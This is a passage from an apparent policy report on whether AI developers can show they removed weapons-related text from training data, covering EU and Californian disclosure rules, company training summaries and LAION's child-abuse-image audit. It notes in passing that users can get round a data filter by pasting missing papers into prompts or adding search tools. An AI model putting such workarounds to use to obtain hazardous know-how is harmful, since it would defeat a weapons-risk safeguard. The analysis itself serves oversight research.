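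A provider might argue in this report that its model cannot help anyone engineer a virus because a filter removed the relevant literature. It would then have to describe the filter, explain why it is robust enough, and admit its limitations, for example that users can paste a missing paper into a prompt. It would also have to explain in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for error, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. One such condition would be connecting the model to a search engine, since it could then look up what it had never learned. Samwald and colleagues list access to additional tools among the changes that can oblige a provider to update its report.

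The provider must support its case with test evidence. It must include all results that bear on the risk, explain how it ran and scored each test, and attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The more its case depends on a safety measure, the more thoroughly it must test that measure. Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than an earlier model that already qualifies as safe or the provider has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator.

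This is far more than a provider has to supply anywhere else, but nearly all of it concerns the finished model. The random samples come from tests, not from the training corpus. Samwald and colleagues do not specifically require an estimate of how many hazardous documents the filter missed, or a sample of the documents that passed through it. External evaluators should receive "relevant training data", but only as appropriate to the risk and the testing method, so a provider could give them very little.

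Data filtering also fits these tests less easily than refusals do. A provider can measure how much refusals reduce a risk by giving evaluators a version of the model without them. It cannot switch off a data filter, because the filter shaped what the model learned from the start. To measure the filter's effect directly, the provider would have to train a second model on unfiltered data, which is affordable for a small research model but probably not for one that costs hundreds of millions of euros to train.

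The tests may make it unnecessary to claim that the developer removed nearly all the hazardous text. If experts try hard to get virus-engineering help from a model and fail, the provider has evidence that the risk is low, whether or not the filter is the reason. If they succeed, even a careful account of the filter will not show that the risk is low. The Model Report therefore provides evidence mainly about the fifth premise, that a model lacks the capability, and only indirectly about whether the developer removed the text.

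Signatories must also keep a detailed description of their safety measures for at least ten years and provide it on request, along with their reasons for choosing particular methods. The AI Office could learn much more about a filter from this than from the Model Report. Signatories publish a summarised version of the report, with a high-level description of the safety measures, only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the measures.

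| Record | Who reads it | Does it cover lawful hazardous content? | Must the provider attach evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Anyone | Only if the provider volunteers it | No |
| Article 10 records | National authorities | No, the standard is fitness for the system's purpose | Authorities can obtain the data itself |
| Model documentation under Annex XI | The AI Office on request, national authorities through it, and business customers in part | Possibly, if the provider treats the material as unsuitable | No |
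| Model Report under the Code | The AI Office; the public may see a shortened version | Yes, if the provider filters such content to reduce a weapons risk | Yes, from tests of the model, with nothing specific required on the corpus |

### Self-declaration and the Commission's powers

A sceptic could object that all the records on general-purpose models begin as the provider's own account. The provider decides what counts as unsuitable data, describes its filter and argues that its safety measures are enough. It also selects the external evaluators, although they must be financially independent of it and it must explain its choice. The provider's statement about its filter remains only a declaration after a regulator receives it. Samwald and colleagues note that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

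A declaration to a regulator carries legal risk. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that responds to a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, up to the same limit as for failing to publish a summary. The threat of a fine should discourage lying, but it does less to prevent honest mistakes. A provider that has read only samples of its corpus may sincerely report that a filter worked when it had missed the most dangerous papers.

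The formal requests of late August 2026 were the first use of these investigatory powers, according to Mondaq's commentary. A company could answer every question in the copyright requests, which covered missing summaries and rightsholders, without mentioning a hazard filter. The safety and security requests could cover hazardous content through the duties in Article 55. Public accounts identify the subjects of the requests, but it remains unclear whether the Commission asked any company how it had filtered weapons-related data.

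Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model directly when the information it has requested is insufficient to judge compliance. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses access risks a fine. If the August requests were the first use of the investigatory powers, the AI Office had not yet evaluated a model under Article 92 when it sent them.

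Government experts could test a model with systemic risk by trying to obtain help with a weapon and seeing how far they got, without relying on the provider's tests. This would be a serious check on the claim that matters most for safety, but it would reveal much less about the training corpus. If the model recited a protocol that the provider claimed to have removed, that would cast doubt on the provider's claim. If it failed to recite the protocol, the experts still could not tell whether the filter had worked, because it could have missed other hazardous documents, or the model could have read the protocol and been unable to recall it.

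To find out which, the AI Office would need to examine the training data. Article 92 mentions the model and its source code but not the corpus. Article 91 lets the Commission request "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance, which could arguably include data samples or the filter's logs. A provider might reply that a request for trillions of tokens goes beyond what is necessary. The case for asking is also weaker for models below the systemic-risk level, because the Act does not require their providers to reduce weapons risks. Such a provider could leave every hazardous paper in its corpus and still have complete and accurate documentation.

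## What developers have disclosed in Europe and California

A provider could still use the summary's optional boxes to say that it had removed a particular class of hazardous material. Four leading American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI) and the Swiss National AI Institute, which develops the fully open Apertus models, have published summaries for recent models. None of the five mentions chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber hazards in its summary.

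### OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, one day before the company placed the model on the EU market. OpenAI ticks the top size band for text, images, audio and video. It names only Common Crawl in the field for large public datasets, and doesn't say which of the archive's many snapshots it used. It describes its other public datasets by type, including "scientific and technical content".

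OpenAI lists kinds of website instead of the required top domains. These include academic and patent repositories, government resources, document-sharing services and regional portals. A biosecurity researcher could infer that the corpus contains research papers, but not which repositories they came from or whether OpenAI left any papers out.

OpenAI describes its private sources even more vaguely. When asked about commercial licences, it ticks "Other" instead of "yes" or "no", and explains that its partnerships may include access to archives. It says its other private data covers "a diverse set of domains and contexts". It also trains on conversations from products such as ChatGPT, subject to users' settings, and on examples that experienced professionals write for it. Nobody outside the company could search any of this material for a dangerous protocol.

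OpenAI's main statement about safety is that the text was "curated and filtered for quality and safety". It makes similar statements about the other kinds of data. OpenAI does not define safety, so the filtering could have targeted pornography, abuse, malicious code, weapons or some mixture of these. The statement would still be true if the corpus contained a working protocol for making a virus more contagious, because OpenAI never said that it had removed such protocols.

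In the field on illegal content, OpenAI describes measures "intended to avoid or remove illegal content under Union law", which "may include" automated filtering, keyword rules, hash-matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files) and classifiers. "Intended" describes an aim, not a result, and "may include" does not commit OpenAI to having used any particular tool. A company that had used only a keyword list could truthfully write the same thing. The measures concern illegal content, so they do not cover the lawful virology paper.

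OpenAI is more precise about copyright. It uses the US Trade Representative's list of notorious piracy markets as a signal when deciding which websites to exclude. The list is public, but using it as a "signal" does not necessarily mean that OpenAI excluded every site on it. OpenAI could similarly have cited an outside standard for hazardous biology, such as the Biosecurity Data Levels, without revealing how its filter works. It wrote "N/A" in the optional box for other information about data processing.

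The language may be this general because it has to remain true of data OpenAI has not yet collected. The company states that its disclosures about types and quantities of data apply to GPT-6 Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle".

OpenAI does not name a hazardous class in the summary or state that it removed one, so the summary does not establish the first premise of an exclusion claim. The company may still run a strict hazard filter.

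### Anthropic, Google, xAI and Apertus

Three other summaries are about as general: Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026), Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers its Gemini 3 Pro family, and xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Apertus 1.5, is far more detailed. The institute publishes, or promises to publish, the model's training data and the code used to prepare it.

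| Provider and model | Large public datasets named | On filtering for safety | On removing illegal content |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Common Crawl | "curated and filtered for quality and safety" | Measures "may include" keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Common Crawl | No separate statement | "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" |
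| Google, Gemini 3 Pro family | None | "safety filtering in-line with Google's commitment to advancing AI safely and responsibly" | The process "may involve" filtering pornographic or violent content and child sexual abuse material |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | None | "curated and filtered for quality and safety" | "filtering, keyword-based rules and model-based classifiers" |
| Swiss National AI Institute, Apertus 1.5 | 18, with links | Removal of "toxic content" | A toxicity classifier, with a link to its training data |

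Anthropic writes that it takes measures, which is firmer than writing that it may take them. But "scoring" and "blocking" could describe almost any filter, and the company doesn't say what it scored or blocked. The template asks for domain names, but Anthropic lists types of website and adds that the data includes addresses ending in .com, .org and .net.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic removed weapons-related text from a pretraining corpus. The summary for Claude Opus 5 does not indicate whether the company used that filter or a similar one for this model.

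Google is the most specific of the four companies about what it considers harmful, but the categories it names do not include weapons. A filter for violent content would be a poor way to find hazardous biology, because a paper on how a virus enters lung cells may contain no violence.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, a document that accompanies the model, states that data processing "involves, on a case-by-case basis" the filtering of harmful content, while the public summary states only that it "may involve" this. Google's lawyers may have had good reason to prefer the weaker wording, since the AI Office can fine a provider over the summary and a claim about what a process may involve is very hard to prove false.

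xAI commits itself a little further than OpenAI, because it writes that its measures "include" classifiers. But it aims them at content "that may be illegal". It also lists "certain scientific text" among its training data and gives no hint of what it left out.

The Swiss institute's summary is much more informative. It gives the amount of text as 17 trillion tokens, where the template requires only a size band, and links to a list of all the pretraining datasets. It also identifies the toxicity classifier precisely enough for a specialist to obtain its training examples. However, toxicity classifiers are designed to detect offensive text, so they are unlikely to flag a dry account of laboratory methods. One of the 18 datasets is a collection of educational, scientific and technical PDFs, which might contain such an account.

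While training Apertus, the developers also left about one token in fifty out of the prediction targets, mainly because of copyright, so that the model would not memorise long passages word for word. This might stop Apertus from reciting a dangerous protocol exactly, but not necessarily from learning the steps.

The Swiss institute therefore does not claim to have excluded weapons material either. But a biosecurity researcher could download the datasets and inspect them, which none of the four companies allows.

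### The slow arrival of the summaries

The large companies published late. The duty applied to new models from August 2025, but in December Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found only short passages about training data in the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and the French developer Mistral's newest models. OpenAI's was a single sentence. Open Future suggested that the companies were delaying until enforcement began. It also suspected that they did not want to admit that they all train on essentially the same public material. It predicted that honest lists of their top domains would be nearly identical, but nobody can test this without the lists.

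According to Google's summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family, the model reached the EU market in November 2025, and the first version of the summary is dated 2 July 2026. So the summary either did not exist or was very hard to find for at least seven months after it was due.

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has followed the summaries most closely. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched in January 2026 and found summaries for four models or model families: Apertus, Hugging Face's SmolLM3, the Polish model Bielik and the image generator Bria 3.2. They also assessed a Microsoft document for Phi-4 that resembled the template but did not claim to follow it. In answer to a question about public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to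 personal information".

By 7 August, five days after enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries and judged that 20 were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By 2 December, the lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, included 80 summaries, and the lab thought another 46 models needed one. The lab calls the figure of 46 preliminary, and some of the cases are debatable. For example, it found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI might not owe a separate summary for Sol if it built Sol from Luna without substantial differences.

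In January, Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements, while Mistral did not respond. Blankvoort and his co-authors asked the four providers with published summaries to discuss the results. Only the Apertus team had replied by the time they wrote. It accepted the criticisms and promised to take them into account in its next summary. OpenAI now states on a help page that it publishes its summaries in accordance with Article 53(1)(d), so it evidently considers them adequate.

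### What a good grade measures

The Dublin researchers grade each summary with 242 metrics. One metric is whether the provider gives its name, and another is whether it gives contact details. For each metric, an evaluator awards 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is missing or unclear, then multiplies the score by a weight for importance. Metrics about clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness produce a transparency grade, and those about accessibility and comprehension produce a usefulness grade.

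The researchers skip questions that do not apply, so a company with simple sources can do well with a short document. Bria, which said it used only licensed data, had little to explain. The researchers also count optional boxes as if they were compulsory, to reward providers who volunteer more information. In the January study, a second person checked each evaluation and recorded no disagreements, but worked alongside the first evaluator rather than grading the summary independently.

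| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad (Pleias) | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 (Swiss AI Initiative) | B+ | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | C | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | D | F |

These grades, from the December list, give a fair picture of which providers filled in the form carefully. The lab's specific complaints are also useful. In August it pointed out that most providers named Common Crawl without the version they used, that none had listed the specific websites it crawled, and that phrases such as "may use" leave readers unsure whether a company did anything at all.

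But a high grade does not show that a summary is true. Only 17 of the 242 metrics concern data processing, which includes respect for copyright and the removal of illegal content. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gave Anthropic 90 percent for transparency in this part of the form and full marks for correctness. Anthropic's whole answer on illegal content was one sentence. The evaluators could not have checked that sentence against Anthropic's private corpus, so "correct" must mean something weaker, such as that the answer addressed the question.

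Disclosure grades closely follow the paperwork, as those for Apertus 1.5 show. AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an evaluation dated 5 August, gave the model C for transparency and C+ for usefulness, mainly because the developers had ticked "yes" for the use of crawlers without giving details. The eight parts of the form averaged about 83 percent for transparency, but the overall score was 54.24, so the crawler questions must have counted for much more than an eighth of the total. By December the grades had risen to B+ for transparency and A+ for usefulness. The model came out in July, before either evaluation, so the improvement cannot reflect cleaner data.

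The lab's August article is partly wrong about xAI's summary for Grok. It says the summary mentions neither the removal of child sexual abuse material nor any relevant measures against illegal content. The summary for Grok 4.5 indeed doesn't mention removing child sexual abuse material, but it does list filtering, keyword rules and classifiers, though vaguely.

Outsiders have learned something new even from weak summaries. In *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Maynard compared 11 entries from his own dataset of the filings. The size bands were almost no help in telling models apart, since Grok 4.5 shared the top band for text with SmolLM3, an open model with three billion parameters. Source types differed more. Meta, OpenAI and xAI reported using all six types he compared, from public datasets to synthetic data, while the first Apertus model used only public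 datasets. Maynard cautions that every figure is self-reported and unaudited.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an older scorecard from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), has the same limit. It gives developers a point for each item they disclose, and several items in its December 2025 edition concern data. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic earned the point for explaining how it acquires data. The evidence was a passage about Claude 4 that mentions public web pages, data from third parties and paid contractors, conversations from users who opted in, and data Anthropic generated itself. Anthropic earned the point without naming a dataset or saying what it had excluded.

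xAI did worse. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gives it no point for the item on user data, which asks for the five largest sources among a developer's own products. It also records "Not disclosed" for an item that, judging by the scoring notes, concerns the name of the company's web crawler and how website owners can opt out. Seven months later, xAI wrote in its EU summary that it uses an "xAI Web Crawler" and trains on conversations with Grok. The legal duty seems to have drawn out some basic facts that a voluntary scorecard did not.

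### California's AB 2013

California has its own disclosure law. AB 2013, the Generative Artificial Intelligence: Training Data Transparency Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems that developers have made available to the public since January 2022, including existing systems that a company has substantially modified. It exempts systems that serve only security or the operation of aircraft, and those that developers built for national security and supply only to federal bodies. A developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on twelve points, which Mondaq sets out in a legal commentary:

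1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose;
3. the number of data points, which may be a range;
4. the types of data points;
5. whether copyright, trademark or patent law protects any of the data;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets;
7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, meaning data about groups of consumers;
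9. whether the developer cleaned, processed or modified the data, and for what purpose;
10. when the developer or others collected the data;
11. when the developer first used the datasets;
12. whether the developer used synthetic data.

The ninth point comes closer to covering hazard filtering than any compulsory field in the European template, because it applies to lawful data and requires developers to state the purpose of their processing. On a literal reading, a developer that removed papers on virus engineering would have to say that it had processed the data and why. But the law does not define how much detail a high-level summary needs. The developer could write that it had filtered the data to improve quality and safety, as OpenAI and xAI did in Europe, without disclosing whether it had removed weapons-related material.

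*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), by researchers at Stanford University, compares rules of this kind with nutrition labels and argues that they often fall short of their aims. The comparison also helps to explain why such rules do little to support claims that something was excluded from training data. AB 2013 requires something like a label giving the amounts of fat and sugar in a biscuit, which doesn't show that the biscuit is free of peanuts. To claim that it is, the manufacturer has to name peanuts and either keep them out of the factory or test for them.

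OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first to file. OpenAI posted a short text that touched on all twelve points, and Anthropic answered them one by one with more explanation. Neither company named a specific dataset in these filings. Both acknowledged that their data may contain personal information, and OpenAI wrote that it includes "data that may be protected by copyright". The European template worked slightly better for identifying datasets, because its field for large public datasets led both companies to name Common Crawl.

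xAI went to court instead. It sued California's attorney general in federal court, and Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, describes two constitutional claims. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without compensation. xAI argues that its knowledge of which data to use is a trade secret, and so a form of property, and that publication would destroy its value. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, which includes some freedom not to speak, and xAI argues that the law forces it to.

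The trade-secret argument has some force. Mondaq notes that many companies regard their choice of datasets and cleaning methods as the secret recipe of their models. A competitor that knew which sources xAI had found valuable could avoid many costly experiments. Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, accepts that companies have a legitimate interest in protecting this advantage, but weighs that interest against the public's many unanswered questions about services people increasingly rely on.

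But the law is, in his words, "modest on its face", and xAI's later disclosure in Europe suggests that the burden is light. By July 2026 xAI had published a summary there that includes much of what California requires, such as whether it used licensed data, synthetic data and conversations with users. Those answers do not appear to reveal any trade secret. xAI's argument would be stronger if California required a list of datasets, which the first filers did not provide.

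When Sokhansanj published his commentary in January 2026, California had not yet enforced AB 2013, and xAI's suit against it was new. The suit's outcome could matter for hazardous content, even though nobody drafted the law with weapons in mind. If a law required developers to describe their hazard filters, they would have to disclose how they clean their data, so they could raise the same trade-secret objection. The state would have a stronger case for that requirement, because the public interest in preventing mass harm outweighs curiosity about sources.

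## Datasheets for datasets, and what audits found in documented data

Companies that fill in legal forms often have commercial reasons to disclose little, but some academic and non-profit groups document their datasets voluntarily and let anyone download them. Their work is the fairest test of the second premise of an exclusion claim, which is that whoever documents a corpus knows what it contains. If these groups overlook harmful material in open data, a company would have to explain why it knows its private corpus any better.

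### The questions in a datasheet

A datasheet is a document in which a dataset's makers answer standard questions about its origin, contents and uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues borrowed the idea from electronics, where even the simplest component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics and test results. Their questions fall into seven groups that follow a dataset's life cycle: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Makers explain why they built the dataset, who paid for it, what items it contains and how many, how they gathered and cleaned them, and who will correct errors.

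None of these questions covers dual-use knowledge, and the closest ones would probably miss a lawful paper on how a virus adapts to a new host. Under composition, dataset makers report data that might be offensive or threatening or cause anxiety "if viewed directly", but few people would find a virology paper upsetting. They also report confidential and sensitive data, but the examples given of sensitive data are all facts about people, such as their health or religion. Under uses, they describe anything that could lead to unfair treatment or "other undesirable harms", such as financial harms and legal risks, and list tasks the dataset should not be used for. A conscientious biologist might mention weapons here, but the wording would not prompt a web-scraping team to do so.

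The most promising question is in the distribution section, where makers state whether export controls or other regulations apply to the dataset "or to individual instances". Governments control some technical information about weapons, but to answer correctly, makers would have to know whether any of it was among their billions of documents.

The gap reflects the concerns of the time. Gebru and colleagues begin with biased systems, such as commercial gender classifiers that were nearly perfect for lighter-skinned men but wrong for up to 33 percent of darker-skinned women. They expected people in different fields to adapt the questions, so a biosecurity group could add one about dangerous methods. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) finds a similar gap in security. The standard questions touch on access, sensitive data and preprocessing, but those on maintenance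 do not specifically address a dataset's security.

When Gebru and colleagues tested a draft of the datasheet on product teams, the teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions that were grouped in one section. The researchers therefore spread those questions through the document and, on the advice of lawyers, replaced direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones. Questions about weapons-related content might also work better as factual questions. "Did you search for methods of enhancing pathogens, and how?" is easier to answer honestly than "Is this dataset dangerous?"

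A datasheet is only a description of a dataset, however good its questions are. Gebru and colleagues write that they did not intend it as "verification or proof of a dataset's composition". They wanted dataset makers to think about their data while there was still time to change it, so they opposed automating the answers.

Several other kinds of record resemble datasheets. A data card, such as the one Google released with its Open Images collection, is a lighter version of a datasheet. A model card describes a trained model rather than its training data. Croissant is a machine-readable format for metadata such as a dataset's name, creators, limitations and collection dates. An AI bill of materials lists a model's components, including its datasets.

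### How fully people complete them

*CroissantMiner* (2026) examined 602 papers that introduce datasets to measure how much of the information needed for a Croissant record they provide. The average paper documented 19.2 of 30 fields, or 64 percent. Over 99 percent gave a name, a description and a creator. More than 90 percent discussed limitations, though a limitation can be anything from a small sample to a missing language. Fewer than a quarter said when the data was collected or explained what was missing from it.

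People who publish datasets on public repositories also tend to document facts that help others use the data. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that about nine in ten datasets had a description of their items and a count, and 95 percent described tasks people had already used them for. Only a couple listed uses that their makers advised against, which is one of the few places in a standard datasheet where a warning about weapons would fit.

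Documentation of models is patchier. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Liang and colleagues found that only 44.2 percent of the models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, had a model card. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) generated bills of materials for models on the same site. The fields that identify a model were almost always complete, but the fields for its datasets, limitations and safety information had major gaps.

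These studies measure whether a question was answered but not whether the answer is true, which is also the weakness of the grades for legal summaries. A better test is to examine a dataset whose makers answered every question and whose contents outsiders later searched.

### What LAION wrote about its filters

LAION-5B is a list of 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, each with its caption. LAION, a non-profit research organisation, built it from Common Crawl with unpaid volunteers and released it in 2022. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, trained it on parts of the dataset.

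LAION considered child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from the start. *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021) describes the filters for a smaller predecessor. The team used CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how closely an image matches a piece of text, to tag images that matched words such as "porn". They then dropped a tagged image if its caption contained words about children, or if CLIP matched the image itself to such words. Schuhmann wrote that LAION did this because it could not guarantee that Common Crawl was free of illegal material.

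The team inspected some of the images the filters had dropped. Many were harmless, so Schuhmann concluded that the procedure was "very conservative". But this inspection could only show how much harmless material LAION had lost. To learn what the filters had missed, the team had to look at the images that remained.

LAION checked 3,456 items by hand for sexual content of any kind, most of it presumably legal. The automatic tags had caught four such images and missed eight. Schuhmann thought the total was too small to matter because it was under 1 percent of the sample. If the sample was typical, though, the 413 million items in the dataset included nearly a million untagged sexual images.

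The datasheet in the appendix to *LAION-5B* answers 59 questions, some with unusual frankness. LAION acknowledges that the dataset contains sexually explicit, racist and abusive material, warns that its safety tags are "not perfect", and calls it "neither safe nor responsible" to put a model trained on the unmodified data into a product. LAION also credits Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, researchers who had already criticised this way of building datasets.

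The datasheet is vague about the material that mattered most, and it never mentions child sexual abuse. Asked about preprocessing, LAION writes that it did none, then says in the next sentence that "certain images were removed on the basis of safety", without giving the kind or number. It answers only "No." when asked whether export controls or other regulatory restrictions apply to the dataset or to individual items.

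LAION's engineers knew that illegal data might remain in the dataset. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023) recounts that in 2021 a researcher asked in a public chat how LAION handled such data, and the lead engineer replied that the team had tried to remove it but "there's no guarantee all of them are out". That warning would have been more useful in the datasheet. External review did not add it either. According to the datasheet, ethics reviewers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, found no serious ethical issues.

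The documentation was right about the problems LAION expected. Google's developers audited the smaller dataset, which they had used for a research version of their image generator Imagen, and found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, much as LAION had warned. LAION understood its data fairly well in general, but knew much less about a tiny class of items that somebody would have to look for deliberately.

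### How Stanford found the material

The search began when Alex Champandard, an outside AI researcher, noticed a link with a Spanish caption that appeared to describe child exploitation and alerted David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory. Champandard also found that a user had flagged a similar entry to Hugging Face in August 2022. One of the dataset's engineers replied seven months later that the link was dead and that the team had removed it anyway.

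After Champandard raised the matter publicly, Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist and the first author of the original paper on model cards, wrote that people had spent a lot of time and energy searching for such material without finding any. Few people were better placed to judge the dataset's documentation, and anyone could download the data. The earlier searchers seem to have lacked a way to recognise the images.

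*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) compared the dataset with records of known abuse images. Thiel started with links that LAION's classifier had tagged as unsafe. He sent them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that computes a perceptual hash, a fingerprint that stays much the same when someone resizes or slightly alters a picture. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully view such images, then checked the matches. Finally, Thiel searched for the nearest neighbours of confirmed images, since pictures of the same victim tended to cluster together.

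According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers never viewed the abuse images themselves. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that they examined over 32 million entries, about one in 180 of those in the dataset. They found 3,226 suspected items, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them.

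Thiel called the result a "significant undercount". Lists of known images are incomplete, many links had stopped working since LAION collected them, and the classifier used to narrow the search made mistakes. Fortune (2023) reports that Stanford scanned no other dataset for the report, so the result doesn't show that LAION's was unusually bad. Other developers who gathered images from the open web could have collected the same pages.

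LAION might have been able to run this search before releasing the data, because it already had the classifier's scores and child-protection organisations had the fingerprints. Thiel told 404 Media that LAION could have used a similar method but did not appear to have consulted child-safety experts when it designed its filters.

### What the cleaned version removed

When LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, its statement still described the original filters as "rigorous" (LAION, 2023). Eight months later, it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, and conceded that current filters alone were not reliable enough to keep such material out of web-scale data (LAION, 2024).

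For the new version, LAION obtained about 16.2 million fingerprints of known material from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and a further 3,114 from Thiel. It compared them with fingerprints of the dataset's images that it had computed in early 2023, so it never had to open a suspect link. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 Stanford had found, though many of the others probably no longer worked.

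LAION now claims that its dataset contains no links to suspected abuse images known to two named organisations as of July 2024. This is much better than its old claim because LAION specifies the class of content, the reference lists, the date and the number of items removed, and anyone with access to the same lists could repeat the comparison. None of the large companies' training summaries is nearly as precise about weapons-related text.

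But LAION also argued that its search refuted claims of many thousands of such links, which is a weak inference. The search compared cryptographic hashes, which change completely if someone alters a single pixel, so it could miss resized copies even of known images. LAION's figures suggest that this limitation mattered. The lists from the two child-protection organisations together matched at most 1,147 links, so at least 1,089 of the 2,236 came only from the fingerprints that Thiel supplied. Without an earlier search by other methods, LAION would have missed about half of the links it removed. A list of known images also could not show how many unknown ones remained.

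The case counts against the second premise. LAION had no trade secrets to protect, filtered for this class of material and published its method, yet it did not know what its dataset contained. The 2,236 links made up one in every 2.6 million items in the dataset, so if LAION had checked another 3,456 items by hand, it would have had roughly a 1 in 750 chance of seeing any of them.

Thiel could audit the dataset without LAION's permission because LAION had published the links, captions and safety scores. LAION argues that this kind of scrutiny is a reason to keep datasets open, and the evidence supports it on this point. If a company had trained on the same links in private, its documentation might have contained the same mistake, and no outsider could have found it.

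An auditor looking for hazardous biology would have an advantage over Thiel, because it is generally lawful to read a virology paper and experts could examine suspect documents themselves. But the biosecurity field does not appear to share a list of dangerous texts comparable to the 16 million fingerprints. Such a list would also work less well, since a perceptual hash can recognise a resized photograph but not a protocol that someone has paraphrased, translated or split between two papers.

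### Would a full inventory help the wrong people?

Because the dataset was open, for about 21 months anyone could download a list that included links to abuse images. Thiel concluded that anyone who had used the list in late 2023 to download the full set of images possessed thousands of illegal ones. LAION could withdraw its own copy of the list but not other people's copies. Thiel had hoped to clean the dataset, but came to think that websites should stop offering it for download.

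Removing the links created another danger, as 404 Media pointed out, because someone could find the worst material by checking which entries were missing from a cleaned version of the dataset. LAION tried to prevent this by removing far more than it needed to. The less strict of its two new versions leaves out about 65 million items, including roughly 29,000 others for each suspected link. People who hold copies of the original can delete all the removed items without learning which links were suspected.

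This would protect hazardous text less well. In many countries it is illegal to view abuse images, even to sort them, but anyone may run a language model over 65 million lawful documents to pick out those about enhancing viruses. Publishing only fingerprints of the removed documents would not solve the problem either, because if the documents came from Common Crawl, someone could fingerprint every page in the archive and find the matches.

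An inventory of the documents that remain in a dataset is safer to publish than a list of those removed. An attacker would learn little from an unmarked list of several billion public web pages that Common Crawl does not already offer, unless the developer adds a good search tool, as LAION did so that people could find pictures of themselves. The case for confidentiality is stronger for licensed archives, private records and text written by models, because an inventory of these could reveal hazardous material that is otherwise hard to find.

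Child-protection organisations use such lists while keeping them confidential. The Internet Watch Foundation holds illegal images under an agreement with British prosecutors, and it shares fingerprints of them rather than the images themselves with organisations that need to filter their data. A biosecurity body could hold lists of dangerous papers on similar terms and compare them with a developer's corpus. The developer could then publish the number of matches and the date of the search without revealing which papers were on the list.

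## When models write, select and describe the training data

People designed LAION's filters and sampled the results, but they still did not know what their dataset contained. In newer pipelines, AI models also evaluate the documents and write many of them, and AI agents can run the pipeline's programs. The person who signs a disclosure may then have read almost none of the data, and has to reconstruct how the dataset was made from records.

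### Models that judge documents

Olmo 3's developers used small classifiers to decide which web pages to drop and which to repeat. Someone who signs a description of this process can know the rule, the totals and any samples people checked by hand, but not how the classifiers treated a particular page unless somebody kept the scores.

If the crawl included the lawful paper on how a virus adapts to a new host, a quality classifier could well put it in the top band because it is careful technical prose. The developers might then train the model on it seven times, increasing its exposure to hazardous text without anyone deciding to.

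To account for such a filter a year later, the signatory would need the exact version of the classifier, because developers retrain their classifiers. The signatory would also need the examples it learned from, the cut-off, and a score for every document, including those the filter dropped. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking (the safety document that accompanies a model), OpenAI writes that it uses "safety classifiers to help prevent or reduce" the use of harmful or sensitive content. OpenAI repeats the sentence for GPT-5.6. Readers can't tell from it whether OpenAI used the same classifier for both models, and its only example of harmful content is sexual material involving minors.

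### Models that write documents

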